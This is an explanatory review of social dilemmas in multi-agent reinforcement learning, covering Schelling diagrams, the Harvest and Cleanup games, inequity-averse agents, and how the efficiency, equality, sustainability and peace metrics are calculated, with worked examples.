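Leibo and colleagues argue that grid worlds justify their added complexity because an agent in one learns whether to cooperate at the same time as it learns how. They acknowledge that payoff tables, being simpler, would be preferable if both led to the same conclusions. In a grid world, cooperating and defecting may each involve a coordination problem. In a narrow corridor, for example, cooperating can mean standing aside to let a partner through, while defecting can mean blocking the way. Learning to cooperate well may also be hard with a partner that consistently defects, because the learner rarely sees cooperation succeed. Changing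 the numbers in a payoff table cannot reproduce these differences in difficulty.

### More than two players

With five players who each choose between two kinds of policy, a full payoff table has 32 cells with five payoffs each. Hughes and colleagues replaced it with a Schelling diagram, which shows what one player earns by cooperating and by defecting as the number of cooperators among the others changes. If the players are interchangeable, the diagram needs only two curves with five points each.

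Hughes and colleagues define R_c(ℓ) and R_d(ℓ) as the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors in a group with ℓ cooperators, and they plot R_c(ℓ + 1) and R_d(ℓ) with ℓ on the horizontal axis. But one of their conditions is R_c(N) > R_c(0), and R_c(0) is undefined because a group without cooperators has no cooperators' payoff to average. Their two-player examples make sense only if the index counts the *other* players who cooperate. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of sequential dilemmas, repeats the condition. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark whose versions of Harvest and Cleanup have hidden rules, removes the ambiguity by defining separate curves over the number of co-players who cooperate.

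Let C(k) and D(k) be a player's payoffs from cooperating and from defecting when k of its co-players cooperate. A game with N players is then a social dilemma if:

1. C(N − 1) > D(0). Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. C(N − 1) > C(0). Mutual cooperation beats being the only cooperator.
3. D(k) > C(k) when k is small (fear), or when k is large (greed), or both.

With two players, C(1), C(0), D(1) and D(0) are R, S, T and P. However, the N-player definition omits one of the four two-player inequalities, 2R > T + S, the condition on taking turns. Chicken with T raised to 6 is therefore a social dilemma under the N-player definition but not under the two-player one.

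Suppose each of five players can contribute 1 point to a fund, which triples the points and divides them equally among the players. If k of the other four contribute, a player nets C(k) = 3(k + 1)/5 − 1 by contributing and D(k) = 3k/5 by not contributing.

| Co-players who cooperate (k) | Cooperating pays | Defecting pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
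| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Each player gets 2 points if everyone cooperates and 0 if everyone defects, while a lone cooperator gets −0.4. A player always gets 0.4 more by defecting than by cooperating, so both greed and fear are present, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A player who switches to cooperation loses 0.4 and gives each of the other four 0.6, which adds 2 points to the group's total.

The group is in equilibrium when no player would gain by switching. With c cooperators, each cooperator has c − 1 cooperating co-players and each defector has c, so equilibrium requires C(c − 1) ≥ D(c − 1) and D(c) ≥ C(c). In this example only c = 0 qualifies, because the defecting curve is higher everywhere. In a game like chicken the curves cross, and in equilibrium some players cooperate and others defect.

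Counting all cooperators instead of only cooperating co-players can change whether a game appears to be a dilemma. Suppose the fund multiplies payments by 6 instead of 3. Each player then gets back 1.2 points for every point it pays in, so paying is always better by 0.2 and there is no dilemma. Yet in a group with four payers, each payer ends with 3.8 and the fifth player with 4.8. Someone who compared payoffs within that group would wrongly conclude that not paying was the better choice, when the fifth player would have ended with 5 by paying.

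### Harvest and Cleanup in detail

Hughes and colleagues drew Schelling diagrams for the two games in which they tested agents that dislike unequal rewards. In both games, each of the five players can fire a beam that fines others. If the beam hits, the player who fired it loses 1 point and the target loses 50. If it misses, no one loses points.

In Harvest, an empty spot's chance of growing a new apple at each step depends on how many apples remain within two horizontal or vertical moves of it.

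| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 | 0.5% | 200 steps |
| 2 | 2% | 50 steps |
| 3 or more | 5% | 20 steps |

These waits apply only while the number of nearby apples stays the same. Episodes last 1,000 steps, so an area with three apples can replace what the players eat many times over, while an area with one apple barely recovers. Sustainable harvesting means picking from dense areas and leaving the apples that link one patch to another. A player who eats a linking apple gets the full point, but the slower regrowth affects everyone.

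In Cleanup, waste appears in the water supply with a probability of 0.5 at each step until it covers 40 percent of the river. Apple growth slows steadily as the waste builds up. Each episode begins with waste just above the level at which apples stop growing, so nobody can earn anything until someone clears some of it with a cleaning beam. The formula in the supplement gives apples a growth probability of 0.125x at a saturation of x. Read literally, this would make apples grow fastest in the dirtiest water, so the description here is the better guide for anyone rebuilding the game.

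Hughes and colleagues call Harvest and Cleanup intertemporal, which means that over a short enough horizon, an individual's best policy is always to defect. Eating the last apple in Harvest brings an immediate reward, as does staying in the orchard while others clean in Cleanup. Gathering doesn't appear to fit this definition, because firing at a rival takes time and is rewarded only later. An impatient agent is therefore likely to harm the group in Harvest but to be fairly peaceful in Gathering.

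To get cooperators and defectors for the diagrams, Hughes and colleagues changed the environments and trained agents in them, instead of sorting trained policies by a threshold. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking apples in sparse areas and counted these agents as cooperators. In Cleanup, they made some agents free riders by removing their ability to clean, and gave the rest a small reward for the group's success to encourage cooperation. They say the resulting diagrams prove that both games are social dilemmas.

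"Prove" is a little strong. Restricting the agents avoids an arbitrary threshold, but it also picks out extreme behaviour. In the unmodified game an agent can clean for a while and then go back to the orchard, and the Cleanup diagram has no curve for that. The diagrams show that each member of a compliant group has a reason to break the rule, but not how hard the rule would be to discover.

### Does the verdict depend on the labels?

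All these procedures first require someone to decide which policies count as cooperative, and that choice can change the result. Suppose each of five players has $1 and may put any part of it into a common fund. The fund multiplies the first 50 cents from each player by 6 and the next 50 cents by 3, then divides the total equally. A player gets back 60 cents from its first 50 cents, a gain of 10 cents, but only 30 cents from its second 50 cents, a loss of 20 cents.

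| "Cooperate" means giving | "Defect" means giving | Each gets if all cooperate | Each gets if all defect | A player's gain from defecting | Dilemma? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50 cents | $4.50 | $3.50 | 20 cents | yes |
| 50 cents | nothing | $3.50 | $1.00 | −10 cents | no |
| $1 | nothing | $4.50 | $1.00 | 10 cents | yes |

The rules are the same in every row. Self-interested players would each give 50 cents and end up with $3.50, a dollar less than they could have, so there is a real conflict. An experimenter who set the bar for cooperation at 50 cents would miss that conflict. Failing to find a dilemma with one pair of policies is therefore weak evidence that a game has none.

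A positive result can mislead too, if the policies differ in skill as well as in selfishness. In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues trained the "cooperators" where apples were plentiful, but also used them to estimate payoffs where apples were scarce. If the cooperators earned less there than the aggressive agents, this could be partly because they had never learned to cope with scarcity. The requirement that mutual cooperation yield a higher payoff than mutual defection gives some protection, since unskilled cooperators are less likely to meet it.

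Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, found a case in which the outcome depended on skill. They used three games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent environments, and took their cooperators and defectors from different training runs. In Commons Harvest, the defectors typically ate the last apple in a patch, while the cooperators held back. In Clean Up, both kinds of agent cleaned the river, but the cooperators started cleaning at a lower level of pollution. Both games qualified as dilemmas.

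In Externality Mushrooms, a red mushroom gives 1 point to the player who eats it, a green one gives 2 points divided among all five players, and a blue one gives 3 points divided among the other four. An orange mushroom destroys red ones. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. A purely selfish agent does better in the long run by eating green, even though it gets only 0.4 points from each one it eats, because it also gets points when other players eat the green mushrooms that grow afterwards.

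The supposed defectors had failed to learn this because the benefit arrives many steps later. The cooperators were more skilled agents that had started alone and gained co-players one at a time. They did learn it, probably because a green mushroom gives each player more reward when fewer share it. The Schelling diagram was useful because it showed that defecting generally brought no advantage, even though the game had looked like a dilemma from its design.

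Willis and colleagues also used a stricter definition, in which any one player's switch from defection to cooperation must raise the group's total payoff, whatever the others do. The stag hunt with a mutual-defection payoff of 2 satisfies all four of the original inequalities but fails this condition, because the total is 4 when both players defect and only 3 when one of them cooperates alone. Whether this game counts as a social dilemma therefore depends on the definition.

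### Tests with fewer labels

Researchers can get around the problem by changing the agents' incentives and checking whether the group does better. Willis and colleagues let each agent keep a fixed share of its rewards and divided the rest equally among the others. In Commons Harvest, selfishly trained agents had stripped the orchard in groups of five or more but sustained it in groups of two to four. With seven players, the group's total reward was 295 when agents kept 33 percent of their rewards and 540 when they kept 29 percent. In Clean Up, the total rose from 3,646 at 33 percent to 4,613 at 25 percent. In Externality Mushrooms, sharing rewards lowered the total slightly.

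This test does not require labelling any policy as cooperative. If sharing rewards raises the agents' total reward, their separate interests were probably holding it down. It is less safe to conclude that those interests did no harm when sharing fails to raise the total, since agents may fail to find a better outcome even when their incentives favour it. The result for Externality Mushrooms is convincing because the Schelling diagram and an analysis of the rules support it.

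*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) avoids labels by defining a Markov game as a social dilemma when its price of anarchy is above 1. The price of anarchy is the highest total return the players could achieve divided by the total at their worst Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, it is 6/2 = 3. The definition is simple, but calculating the price of anarchy requires knowing the equilibria, and nobody can list those of Harvest. The measure also doesn't distinguish greed from fear. For games as large as Harvest, researchers still have to sample some policies and explain how they chose them.

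Guo and colleagues defined cooperators and defectors by their aims instead of their behaviour. They used five copies of the same language model, GPT-6 Luna, as the players, and prompted cooperators to care about the whole group and defectors to care only about their own scores. A defector could still clean the river to raise its own score. Guo and colleagues ran every mix from zero to five cooperators, with three random seeds for each.

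In their version of Harvest, defecting earned more than cooperating however many co-players cooperated, so the game had both greed and fear. Their version of Cleanup had only greed. Because apples grow only if someone cleans, a lone cooperator among four defectors earned more than a player did when all five defected. Cleanup therefore resembles chicken, where everyone does worst if nobody gives way.

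Whether fear gives players a motive to defect may depend on how fast the river gets dirty. Willis and colleagues note that with the default settings of Clean Up, pollution builds up faster than one agent can remove it. A lone cleaner would presumably gain nothing from cleaning and have reason to stop. Two games with the same name and story can give players different motives to defect, so a paper that reports cooperation in "Cleanup" should also report the diagram for its own version.

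### Players with unequal payoffs

A single pair of curves works only if all players are interchangeable. To cover players who differ, Demir and colleagues extended their player-by-player conditions from payoff tables to Markov games. A player's R is its expected return when everyone cooperates, T when it alone defects, S when it alone cooperates, and P when everyone defects. A sequential social dilemma is asymmetric if at least one of these values differs between two players in some state while every player's values still satisfy the four conditions.

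The fourth condition, as written, requires that all players have greed or all have fear. Suppose one player has the payoffs of chicken, with greed but no fear, and the other has those of the stag hunt, with fear but no greed. Both have a reason to defect, but their game doesn't meet the definition. This seems to be an accident of the wording. A condition that let players have different motives would be closer to the idea of a dilemma.

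One test game is a version of Coins, in which red and blue coins appear on a grid and each of two players has its own colour. A player earns points for collecting any coin, but the other player loses points if the coin is their colour. In the asymmetric version, the high-reward player earns 1.5 points per coin and loses 3 when the other player takes a coin of its colour. The low-reward player earns 0.5 and loses 1.

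To apply the definition in a rough calculation, suppose 50 coins of each colour appear, cooperators collect only their own colour, and players who both pursue a colour each get half of its coins.

| Who defects | High-reward player | Low-reward player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| High-reward player only | 112.5 | −12.5 | 100 |
| Low-reward player only | −37.5 | 37.5 | 0 |
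| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both players face a prisoner's dilemma. The high-reward player gains 37.5 by exploiting a cooperator, the low-reward player gains 12.5, and both get nothing if both defect. The group's total falls from 100 to 0 when only the low-reward player defects, but it stays at 100 when only the high-reward player defects, because that player gains as much as its partner loses. Under the stricter definition used by Willis and colleagues, the game would not be a social dilemma.

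Demir and colleagues checked their games with a separate pair of curves for each type of player. They enforced cooperation by restricting what cooperators could do. In Coins, a cooperator could not take the other player's coins, and in Harvest, it could not fire its beam or pick apples in sparse areas. Defecting brought both types a higher reward in each game. In another version of Coins, when one particular player stole a coin, only coins of that player's colour appeared for the next 25 steps. The player with the advantage changed as cooperation increased.

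In the ten-player Harvest, five players earn 1.5 per apple and five earn 0.5, so it matters which type of co-players cooperate as well as how many. Each player has four co-players of its own type and five of the other, which gives 30 possible combinations of cooperators instead of the ten points on an ordinary curve. A diagram that plots only the number of cooperators has to average over these combinations or choose among them.

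## Why does reward alone not show what a group of learners has done?

A Schelling diagram shows what a player stands to gain by cooperating or defecting, but researchers need a separate measure of what a group of learners does over thousands of episodes. For a program that learns alone, its return is enough. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) put a single agent in an orchard small enough for it to strip bare, where, as in Harvest, apples grew back faster near other apples. The agent's return rose over training until it had learned a nearly optimal route, which kept the orchard alive. Since no other agent could eat the apples it left, it got the full benefit of its restraint, so a higher return meant that it was managing the orchard better.

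### Many returns and no agreed order

Each agent in a group has its own return, and one agent's return can rise while another's falls. Suppose three agents receive returns of 5 each under one set of policies, and 12, 6 and 0 under another. The total rises from 15 to 18, but the lowest return falls from 5 to 0. Neither outcome is a Pareto improvement on the other. Ranking them requires a welfare function, which combines the returns into one number, and people disagree about which function to use.

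An agent's return also depends on what the other agents have learned. In the stag hunt, for example, an agent that keeps cooperating earns less once its partner defects more often. In a shared orchard, an agent can learn to pick apples faster and still collect fewer, because the others have become faster too.

When there is only one learner, everyone can judge it by its return. No single number has that status for a group with mixed incentives. Perolat and colleagues write that in such systems "there is no scalar metric that can adequately track the state of the system". Taken literally, this is too strong, since anyone who has chosen a welfare function can track its value. But a single number can stay the same while the group's behaviour changes completely, as happens in their main experiment.

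### Plenty, collapse and recovery

Twelve independent learners shared a larger orchard, which several agents could easily strip of apples but one could not. At each step, an empty spot had a 10 percent chance of growing an apple if there were more than four apples within a radius of two squares, a 1 percent chance if there were one or two, and no chance if there were none. Each agent used Q-learning and saw only the part of the map around it.

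The agents also had a beam like the one in Gathering, except that a single hit put an agent in time-out for 25 steps. A hit did not directly change anyone's score, unlike the 50-point fines in Harvest, so the group's total reward was the number of apples eaten.

Perolat and colleagues tracked four measures during training: efficiency (the group's total reward per step), equality, sustainability (how late in the episode agents collect apples, on average) and peace (the average number of agents not in time-out). They divided training into three phases.

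In the first phase, called naïvety, the agents wandered about and ate apples when they came across them. The orchard stayed full, and efficiency was close to the highest it would ever reach. The agents found no benefit in firing and soon stopped, so peace rose. They had not learned any of this restraint, because the training schedule made them act entirely at random at first, and agents that move at random are slow to collect apples.

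The second phase, tragedy, began after about 900 episodes. By then the agents had learned to head for dense areas and harvest them quickly, which left the apples no time to grow back. The orchard was bare about 500 steps into an episode. At the low point, the agents gathered less than half as many apples per episode as they had by moving at random. Returns fell because each agent had become much better at picking apples, but someone who saw only the returns might conclude that the learning algorithm had broken down.

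The third phase, maturity, began after about 1,500 episodes. Agents discovered that when apples were scarce, removing a rival left more for themselves. They then learned to fire even when apples were increasingly plentiful. Peace declined steadily, while efficiency and sustainability recovered and eventually rose slightly above their original levels.

Conflict could help the orchard because an agent in time-out eats nothing. One hit removes an agent for 25 steps of a 1,000-step episode, so keeping four of the twelve agents out at all times would take 160 hits. The other eight could then harvest with less risk of exhausting the stock. To check this explanation, Perolat and colleagues repeated the experiment without the beam. Sustainability ended up considerably lower, and the agents frequently emptied the orchard before the episode ended. The beam was therefore necessary for most of the recovery.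 This comparison doesn't show how much of the effect came from fewer agents harvesting at once and how much from agents learning to avoid each other.

### Restraint behind a fence

A further experiment suggests that keeping others out matters. Only one of the twelve agents could fire, and it learned to patrol a small part of the map, drive the others away and harvest sustainably there. The other eleven roamed more widely, generally exhausted the rest of the orchard and earned less. The armed agent was in much the same position as the single learner in the small orchard, because no other agent could eat what it left. The group average makes such an episode look moderately sustainable, although one part of the orchard is thriving and the rest is bare.

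Perolat and colleagues then gave every agent the beam again and built four maps that varied how easily agents could keep others out of a region. On two maps, each walled region had a single entrance. A third had extra entrances, and the fourth had no interior walls. Returns were more unequal where regions were easier to guard, because the first agent to learn to hold one could take most of the rewards for a long time.

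How long this lead lasted depended on the map. The other agents eventually caught up with the early leader when the enclosed regions were equally productive, but never did when one region had denser apples that grew back faster. On the maps with extra entrances or no walls, learning first gave no lasting advantage. An equality score for a single episode did not show whether the same agent always won or a different one won each time, so the researchers had to follow individual agents across training.

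They also drew Schelling diagrams at two points in training to compare policies that fire with policies that don't. After 500 episodes, each additional agent that refrained from firing lowered the returns of everyone else. After 3,000 episodes, firing earned more than not firing whatever the others did, so the only equilibrium was for all twelve agents to fire. The group's average return was highest when only five fired, so the equilibrium was not the best outcome for the group, as in other social dilemmas.

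In the better arrangement, however, five agents still had to fire, and they earned more than the seven that held back. A researcher who judged groups by their average return would have to prefer this outcome to one in which nobody fires. Once more than five agents were holding back, each additional one raised the returns of the agents that fired and lowered the returns of the others that held back. This makes "cooperate" an awkward name for holding back in such a game, and the group's average return does not reveal the problem.

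### Envy, guilt and the price of fines

Agents in this commons fired to get more apples. Hughes and colleagues gave their agents in Harvest and Cleanup a different reason to fire, by adding a dislike of unequal rewards. They took the idea from a model of human behaviour that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. In a group of N players with rewards r, player i acts as if its reward were

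U_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0),

where both sums run over the other players j. The first sum adds up how far player i is behind each player who has more, and α sets how much this costs it. The second adds up how far it is ahead of each player who has less, and β sets the cost of that. Hughes and colleagues loosely call the two terms envy and guilt.

In a grid world, agents eat apples at different moments, so comparing their rewards at a single step would mean little. The agents instead compared running totals in which older rewards gradually fade:

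e_j(t) = γλ × e_j(t − 1) + r_j(t),

where γ is the discount factor and λ sets how quickly the totals fade. Every agent could see every other agent's total. The printed formula for grid worlds has a wrong subscript in its guilt term, so anyone rebuilding the agents should follow the formula for single rewards above and replace the comparisons of r with comparisons of e.

The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose one of five agents has a running total of 9 and the other four have 1 each. Each of the four is 8 behind the leader, so envy subtracts 5/4 × 8 = 10 points from its reward at every step. If one of them fines the leader, it loses 1 point and its own total drops to 0. The leader's total falls far below zero, so the agent now envies only the other three, who are each 1 ahead of it, and this envy subtracts 3.75 points. Ignoring fading and new apples, the agent's loss is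 4.75 points, including the point it lost by fining, instead of 10. This makes fining attractive even though it brings in no apples.

The leader's guilt in the same situation lowers its reward by 0.05/4 × 32 = 0.4 points per step. The leader can reduce this penalty by eating less or by helping the others eat more. In Cleanup, clearing waste does both, because it takes the leader away from the apples and makes more apples grow for everyone else.

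The experiments tested envy and guilt separately, comparing each with selfish agents trained by the same algorithm. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents learned to achieve a high collective return, with two of them regularly clearing large amounts of waste. Envy brought no such benefit. Hughes and colleagues explain that a fine may push an agent to try something new but doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

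Harvest gave the opposite result. Guilt helped only slightly, because an agent's lead over the others depends on the changing pattern of apples near it and is a noisy guide to sustainable picking. Envy helped much more, and one envious agent among five was enough, because it fined the agents that harvested too fast. In Cleanup, guilt worked only if a large part of the group had it, since selfish agents could exploit the guilty ones.

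In both games, the extra reward stopped helping when Hughes and colleagues delayed it. They take this as evidence that the dislike of inequality works as an early warning. Overharvesting reduces an agent's apples only much later, while the penalty for being ahead, or a fine from an envious neighbour, comes at about the time the agent overharvests.

The Harvest result is a good example of what a total can hide. Each successful fine takes 51 points from the group, so

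collective return = apples eaten − 51 × successful fines.

A group that eats 290 apples without fining anyone and a group that eats 800 apples but loses 510 in reward to ten fines both have a collective return of 290. The first may have stripped the orchard, while the second has kept it productive. Hughes and colleagues plotted apples eaten, collective return and sustainability separately. Envious agents improved on selfish ones in all three, but comparing apples with collective return showed that fines had wasted a huge amount of what the group gathered. Had the paper reported only collective return, the improvement would have looked like a modest success at sharing the orchard, and had it left collective return out, nobody would have noticed the loss from fines.

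Later results with the same kind of agent are less encouraging. Mohamed and colleagues retrained it with a different learning algorithm and tuned its weights for each game. In Clean Up, five such agents earned 964 points in total, compared with 248 for selfish learners. In Commons Harvest, where only fines can push a total below zero, seven of them averaged −1,935, compared with 211 for selfish learners.

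That average comes from eight training runs, and its 95 percent interval is plus or minus 4,576. One run at about −15,500 and seven close to zero would produce such an interval, so most groups had probably almost stopped harvesting, while one kept firing. This fits the report by Mohamed and colleagues of both kinds of failure. Their version of the game differs from the one in the 2018 experiment, so their result doesn't refute the earlier one. But it does show that envy can destroy cooperation as well as enforce it, and that an average over runs can hide two different failures.

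### Is the group's total enough?

The collective return registered the collapse in the twelve-agent commons, but it does not show how the returns were divided among the agents. In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, Kim and Sycara (2025) write that many methods for encouraging cooperation aim mainly to raise the collective return. They object that fairness concerns how agents divide the returns, whatever the total.

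Experiments by Mohamed and colleagues show how large the difference can be. The "benevolent" agents in the table receive extra reward when the others' average reward rises. The inequity-averse agents in the second row cannot see the others' rewards, so they estimate them with their own model.

| Game | Agents | Group's total | Poorest agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up, 5 agents | Benevolent | 1,530 | 0 |
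| Clean Up, 5 agents | Inequity-averse, with estimated rewards | 1,353 | 252 |
| Commons Harvest, 7 agents | Selfish | 211 | 27.9 |
| Commons Harvest, 7 agents | Benevolent | 657 | 0.6 |

In Clean Up, the benevolent group split into eaters and cleaners. The richest agent ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing, while the two poorest did 96 percent of the cleaning. In the inequity-averse group, each agent did about a fifth of both the eating and the cleaning. The uncertainty ranges of the two groups' collective returns overlap, so this metric barely separates them, but the rewards of their poorest agents clearly differ.

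An agent that cares about the *average* of the others' rewards can still leave some of them with nothing, because it treats one of them eating 100 apples the same as four of them eating 25 each. It will also keep cleaning as long as somebody eats. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) therefore adds a measure of how evenly agents share the labour, which is 0 when one agent does all the work and 1 when all do the same amount.

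Commons Harvest shows why equality should not replace total reward as the metric. The selfish agents got almost equal shares, about 30 apples each, because they stripped the orchard together. They ate their apples at step 46 on average, compared with step 195 for the benevolent agents. The benevolent agents made the orchard last longer and tripled the total, but almost all the extra apples went to one agent.

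Total reward is easier to defend as a measure if agents can share their rewards afterwards. In Clean Up, an even split of 1,530 points would give each of the five agents 306, more than the average of 271 in the fairer group. On this view, a group should produce as much as it can and compensate the cleaners later. The argument holds when the cleaners are compensated, but agents in these games usually cannot transfer points. Some experiments let them give gifts, and the results then depend on whether the researcher counts those gifts. Kim and Sycara leave gifts out of their measure of fairness because gifts are not part of the task's own reward.

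Even the highest possible total reward may not show how the reward is divided among the agents. In Escape Room with five agents, at least three must pull a lever, losing 1 point each, before the others can leave through a door and earn 10 each. The highest possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. A group can reach it whether the same three agents always pull the lever or all five take turns. In the first case, three agents lose a point in every episode and the other two gain 10, while in the second, each agent averages 3.4.

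Mohamed and colleagues trained groups of agents to escape, and every group settled on fixed roles. They then gave the agents a running record that made further gains worth less to those who had been ahead in earlier episodes. The agents shared the lever more evenly, but total reward fell to about a quarter of the maximum because they had no way to know whose turn it was. Judged by total reward alone, the change was a serious failure, even though it solved the problem it was meant to solve.

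Collective return also does not show how a group protects its resource. Perolat's agents gathered about as many apples in the mature phase as in the naïve phase, and over about the same part of the episode. A group that had learned to leave apples on the trees voluntarily could match both results, and efficiency and sustainability would then not distinguish the three groups. The peace measure would separate only the mature group, which relied on firing. Distinguishing learned restraint from clumsy picking takes other evidence, such as a recording of the agents' behaviour.

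Training agents on the group's total reward raises further problems. Kim and Sycara note that it can encourage some agents to clean all the time. Hughes and colleagues decided against it for several reasons. It assumes away the question they wanted to study, how cooperation can arise among separate individuals. As the group grows, telling whose action earned the shared reward also gets harder. In realistic settings, agents may not have access to each other's rewards, and those trained on a shared reward may depend too closely on their particular training partners.

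Average reward also does not always show what needs to change. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write a program to control ten agents and revise it three times after receiving test results. The results gave either the average reward per agent alone or that reward along with efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. In this version of Cleanup, agents lost 1 point for cleaning. If too few agents cleaned, pollution stopped the apples from growing. If too many did, the group lost more points by cleaning than it gained from the extra apples. The average reward could be the same in both cases, which Gallego calls feedback aliasing. Low sustainability points to too little cleaning, and low equality to too much.

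In Cleanup, programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro earned the group 2.75 points per step with the extra measures and 1.79 without them. Claude Sonnet 4.6's programs earned 1.37 and 1.14. In Gathering, where Gallego argues that the reward alone already shows how to improve, Gemini's programs earned 4.59 with the measures and 4.58 without them. The Cleanup programs also fit the explanation, since those written with the extra measures adjusted the number of cleaners to the level of pollution, while the others assigned fixed roles.

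The evidence is still limited because each condition had only three independent runs and the ranges of Gemini's results in Cleanup overlap. The models that saw the extra measures also received a definition of each one, and a definition of sustainability might lead a model to account for pollution even without a score. Giving a third group the definitions but not the scores would show which had helped.

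## How are efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace calculated?

Gallego scored the language models with four formulas that Perolat and colleagues wrote for their twelve-agent orchard. Later studies mostly reuse these formulas, sometimes with small modifications that change the scores. Computing all four requires a log of each agent's reward at every step and of the steps it spent in time-out.

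Efficiency: U = 𝔼[Σ_i R_i / T]

Equality: E = 1 − Σ_i Σ_j |R_i − R_j| / (2N × Σ_i R_i)

Sustainability: S = 𝔼[(1/N) × Σ_i t_i]

Peace: P = 𝔼[N × T − Σ_i Σ_t I_i(t)] / T

The symbols have these meanings:

- N is the number of agents and T the number of steps in an episode. Sums over i and j run over the agents, and sums over t run over the steps.
- R_i is agent i's return.
- t_i is the average step at which agent i received a positive reward.
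- I_i(t) is 1 if agent i is in time-out at step t and 0 otherwise.
- 𝔼 is the average over episodes, which differ because chance affects both the agents' actions and the growth of apples.

The letters R, S, T and P have nothing to do here with the four payoffs of a matrix game.

### Efficiency and its units

Perolat and colleagues describe efficiency as an average over players, but their formula divides the group's total reward by the number of steps. Hughes and colleagues use the same description and formula under the name "collective return". Du and colleagues use that name for the plain total, and Demir and colleagues report the total divided by the number of agents. If four agents gather 25 apples each in 100 steps, the total is 100, which is 1 per step or 25 per agent. All three versions rank groups in the same order if the number of agents and the length of the episode stay the same.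 If either changes, readers have to convert the scores to compare them. For example, Gemini's 2.75 points per step in Gallego's Cleanup equals an average of 275 points per agent, with ten agents and 1,000 steps.

The returns in these formulas are undiscounted, although the agents learn from discounted rewards. With γ = 0.99, 25 apples gathered at steady intervals over 100 steps have a discounted value of about 16 at the start of the episode, while 25 apples gathered in the last 25 steps have a value of about 10. Efficiency counts 25 in both cases. R_i should also exclude penalties for envy or guilt, because they change the reward an agent learns from, not what it gathers.

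### Equality and the Gini coefficient

Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. The coefficient is the average absolute difference between the returns of every ordered pair of agents, including each agent paired with itself, divided by twice the average return. Du and colleagues write the denominator as 2N² times the average return, which equals the 2N times the total return in the formula above.

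Suppose four agents have returns of 85, 5, 5 and 5. Of the 16 ordered pairs, six have a gap of 80 and ten have no gap, so the gaps add up to 480 and average 30. The average return is 25. The Gini coefficient is the average gap divided by twice the average return, or 30/50 = 0.6, and equality is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

If k of the N agents get equal amounts and the rest get nothing, equality is k/N. For example, a group of ten scores 0.4 if four of its members split all the apples equally.

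### Four groups in one orchard

Four groups of four agents each play one episode of 100 steps:

- In group A, each agent picks an apple every fourth step, 25 in all.
- In group B, each agent picks an apple every second step for 20 steps, 10 in all. The orchard is then bare.
- In group C, one agent picks 85 apples and the other three pick 5 each, all at a steady rate.
- In group D, nobody picks anything for 75 steps. Each agent then picks one apple per step, 25 in all.

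| Group | Efficiency | Equality | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: steady and even | 1 | 1 | about 50 |
| B: early collapse | 0.4 | 1 | 11 |
| C: near-monopoly | 1 | 0.4 | about 50 |
| D: late harvest | 1 | 1 | 88 |

Efficiency is the same for groups A, C and D, so it separates only three of the six pairs. Equality is the same for A, B and D, so it also separates only three pairs, and B gets a perfect equality score even though it collapsed. Sustainability separates every pair except A and C.

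Together, the three metrics distinguish all six pairs of groups. Groups A and C differ only in equality, and A and D only in sustainability, so a paper that left out either metric would report two very different episodes as identical. No two of these four groups differ only in efficiency, but a fifth group whose agents each picked 10 apples at a steady rate would differ from A only in that metric.

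### Peace

If nobody fires, peace is 4 in each of these groups. If three hits in group A each put an agent in time-out for 25 steps, the agents spend 75 of their 400 agent-steps out of the game, and peace is (400 − 75)/100 = 3.25. This means that, on average, 3.25 of the four agents were in play.

The maximum peace score is the number of agents, N, so raw scores from groups of different sizes are not comparable. The same three hits among twelve agents would give 11.25. Dividing by N gives the share of agent-steps spent in play, which is 81 percent in the first case and 94 percent with twelve agents.

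Peace depends only on how many agents are out of the game at each step, not on who fired. An agent that fires throughout the episode but is never hit counts as peaceful at every step, and shots that miss don't affect the metric. The definition in Gallego's prompts, agents "not involved in attack beam conflicts", is therefore broader than the formula. A hit ten steps before the end of the episode lowers the total by ten agent-steps instead of 25.

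In Hughes and colleagues' versions of Harvest and Cleanup, fines do not remove anyone from play, so peace would always equal N. Hughes and colleagues left the metric out and used P for the number of waste squares the group cleaned.

### Why total monopoly does not score zero

When one agent takes everything, k is 1 and equality is 1/N, which is 0.5 for two agents, 0.25 for four and about 0.08 for twelve. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reports the Gini coefficient for two players, so it gives 0.5 as the value for complete inequality. A reader used to a scale from 0 to 1 could mistake that 0.5 for moderate inequality.

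*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* replaces the N in the denominator with N − 1, so that total monopoly scores 0. This change lowers group C's score from 0.4 to 0.2. The two versions have the same name and look almost alike, but their scores differ widely for small groups. With two selfish agents in Cleanup, the corrected formula gave an equality of 0.34, while the original would have given 0.67 for the same returns.

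Equality also depends on where the zero of the reward scale lies. Doubling every return leaves equality unchanged, because the gaps and the total both double, but giving every agent the same bonus raises it. If each agent in group C received 100 extra points for taking part, the gaps would stay the same while the total rose from 100 to 500, and equality would rise from 0.4 to 0.88. A count of apples has a natural zero, but in a game that adds a fixed reward per step, the researcher has to decide whether to count that reward.

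### Returns below zero

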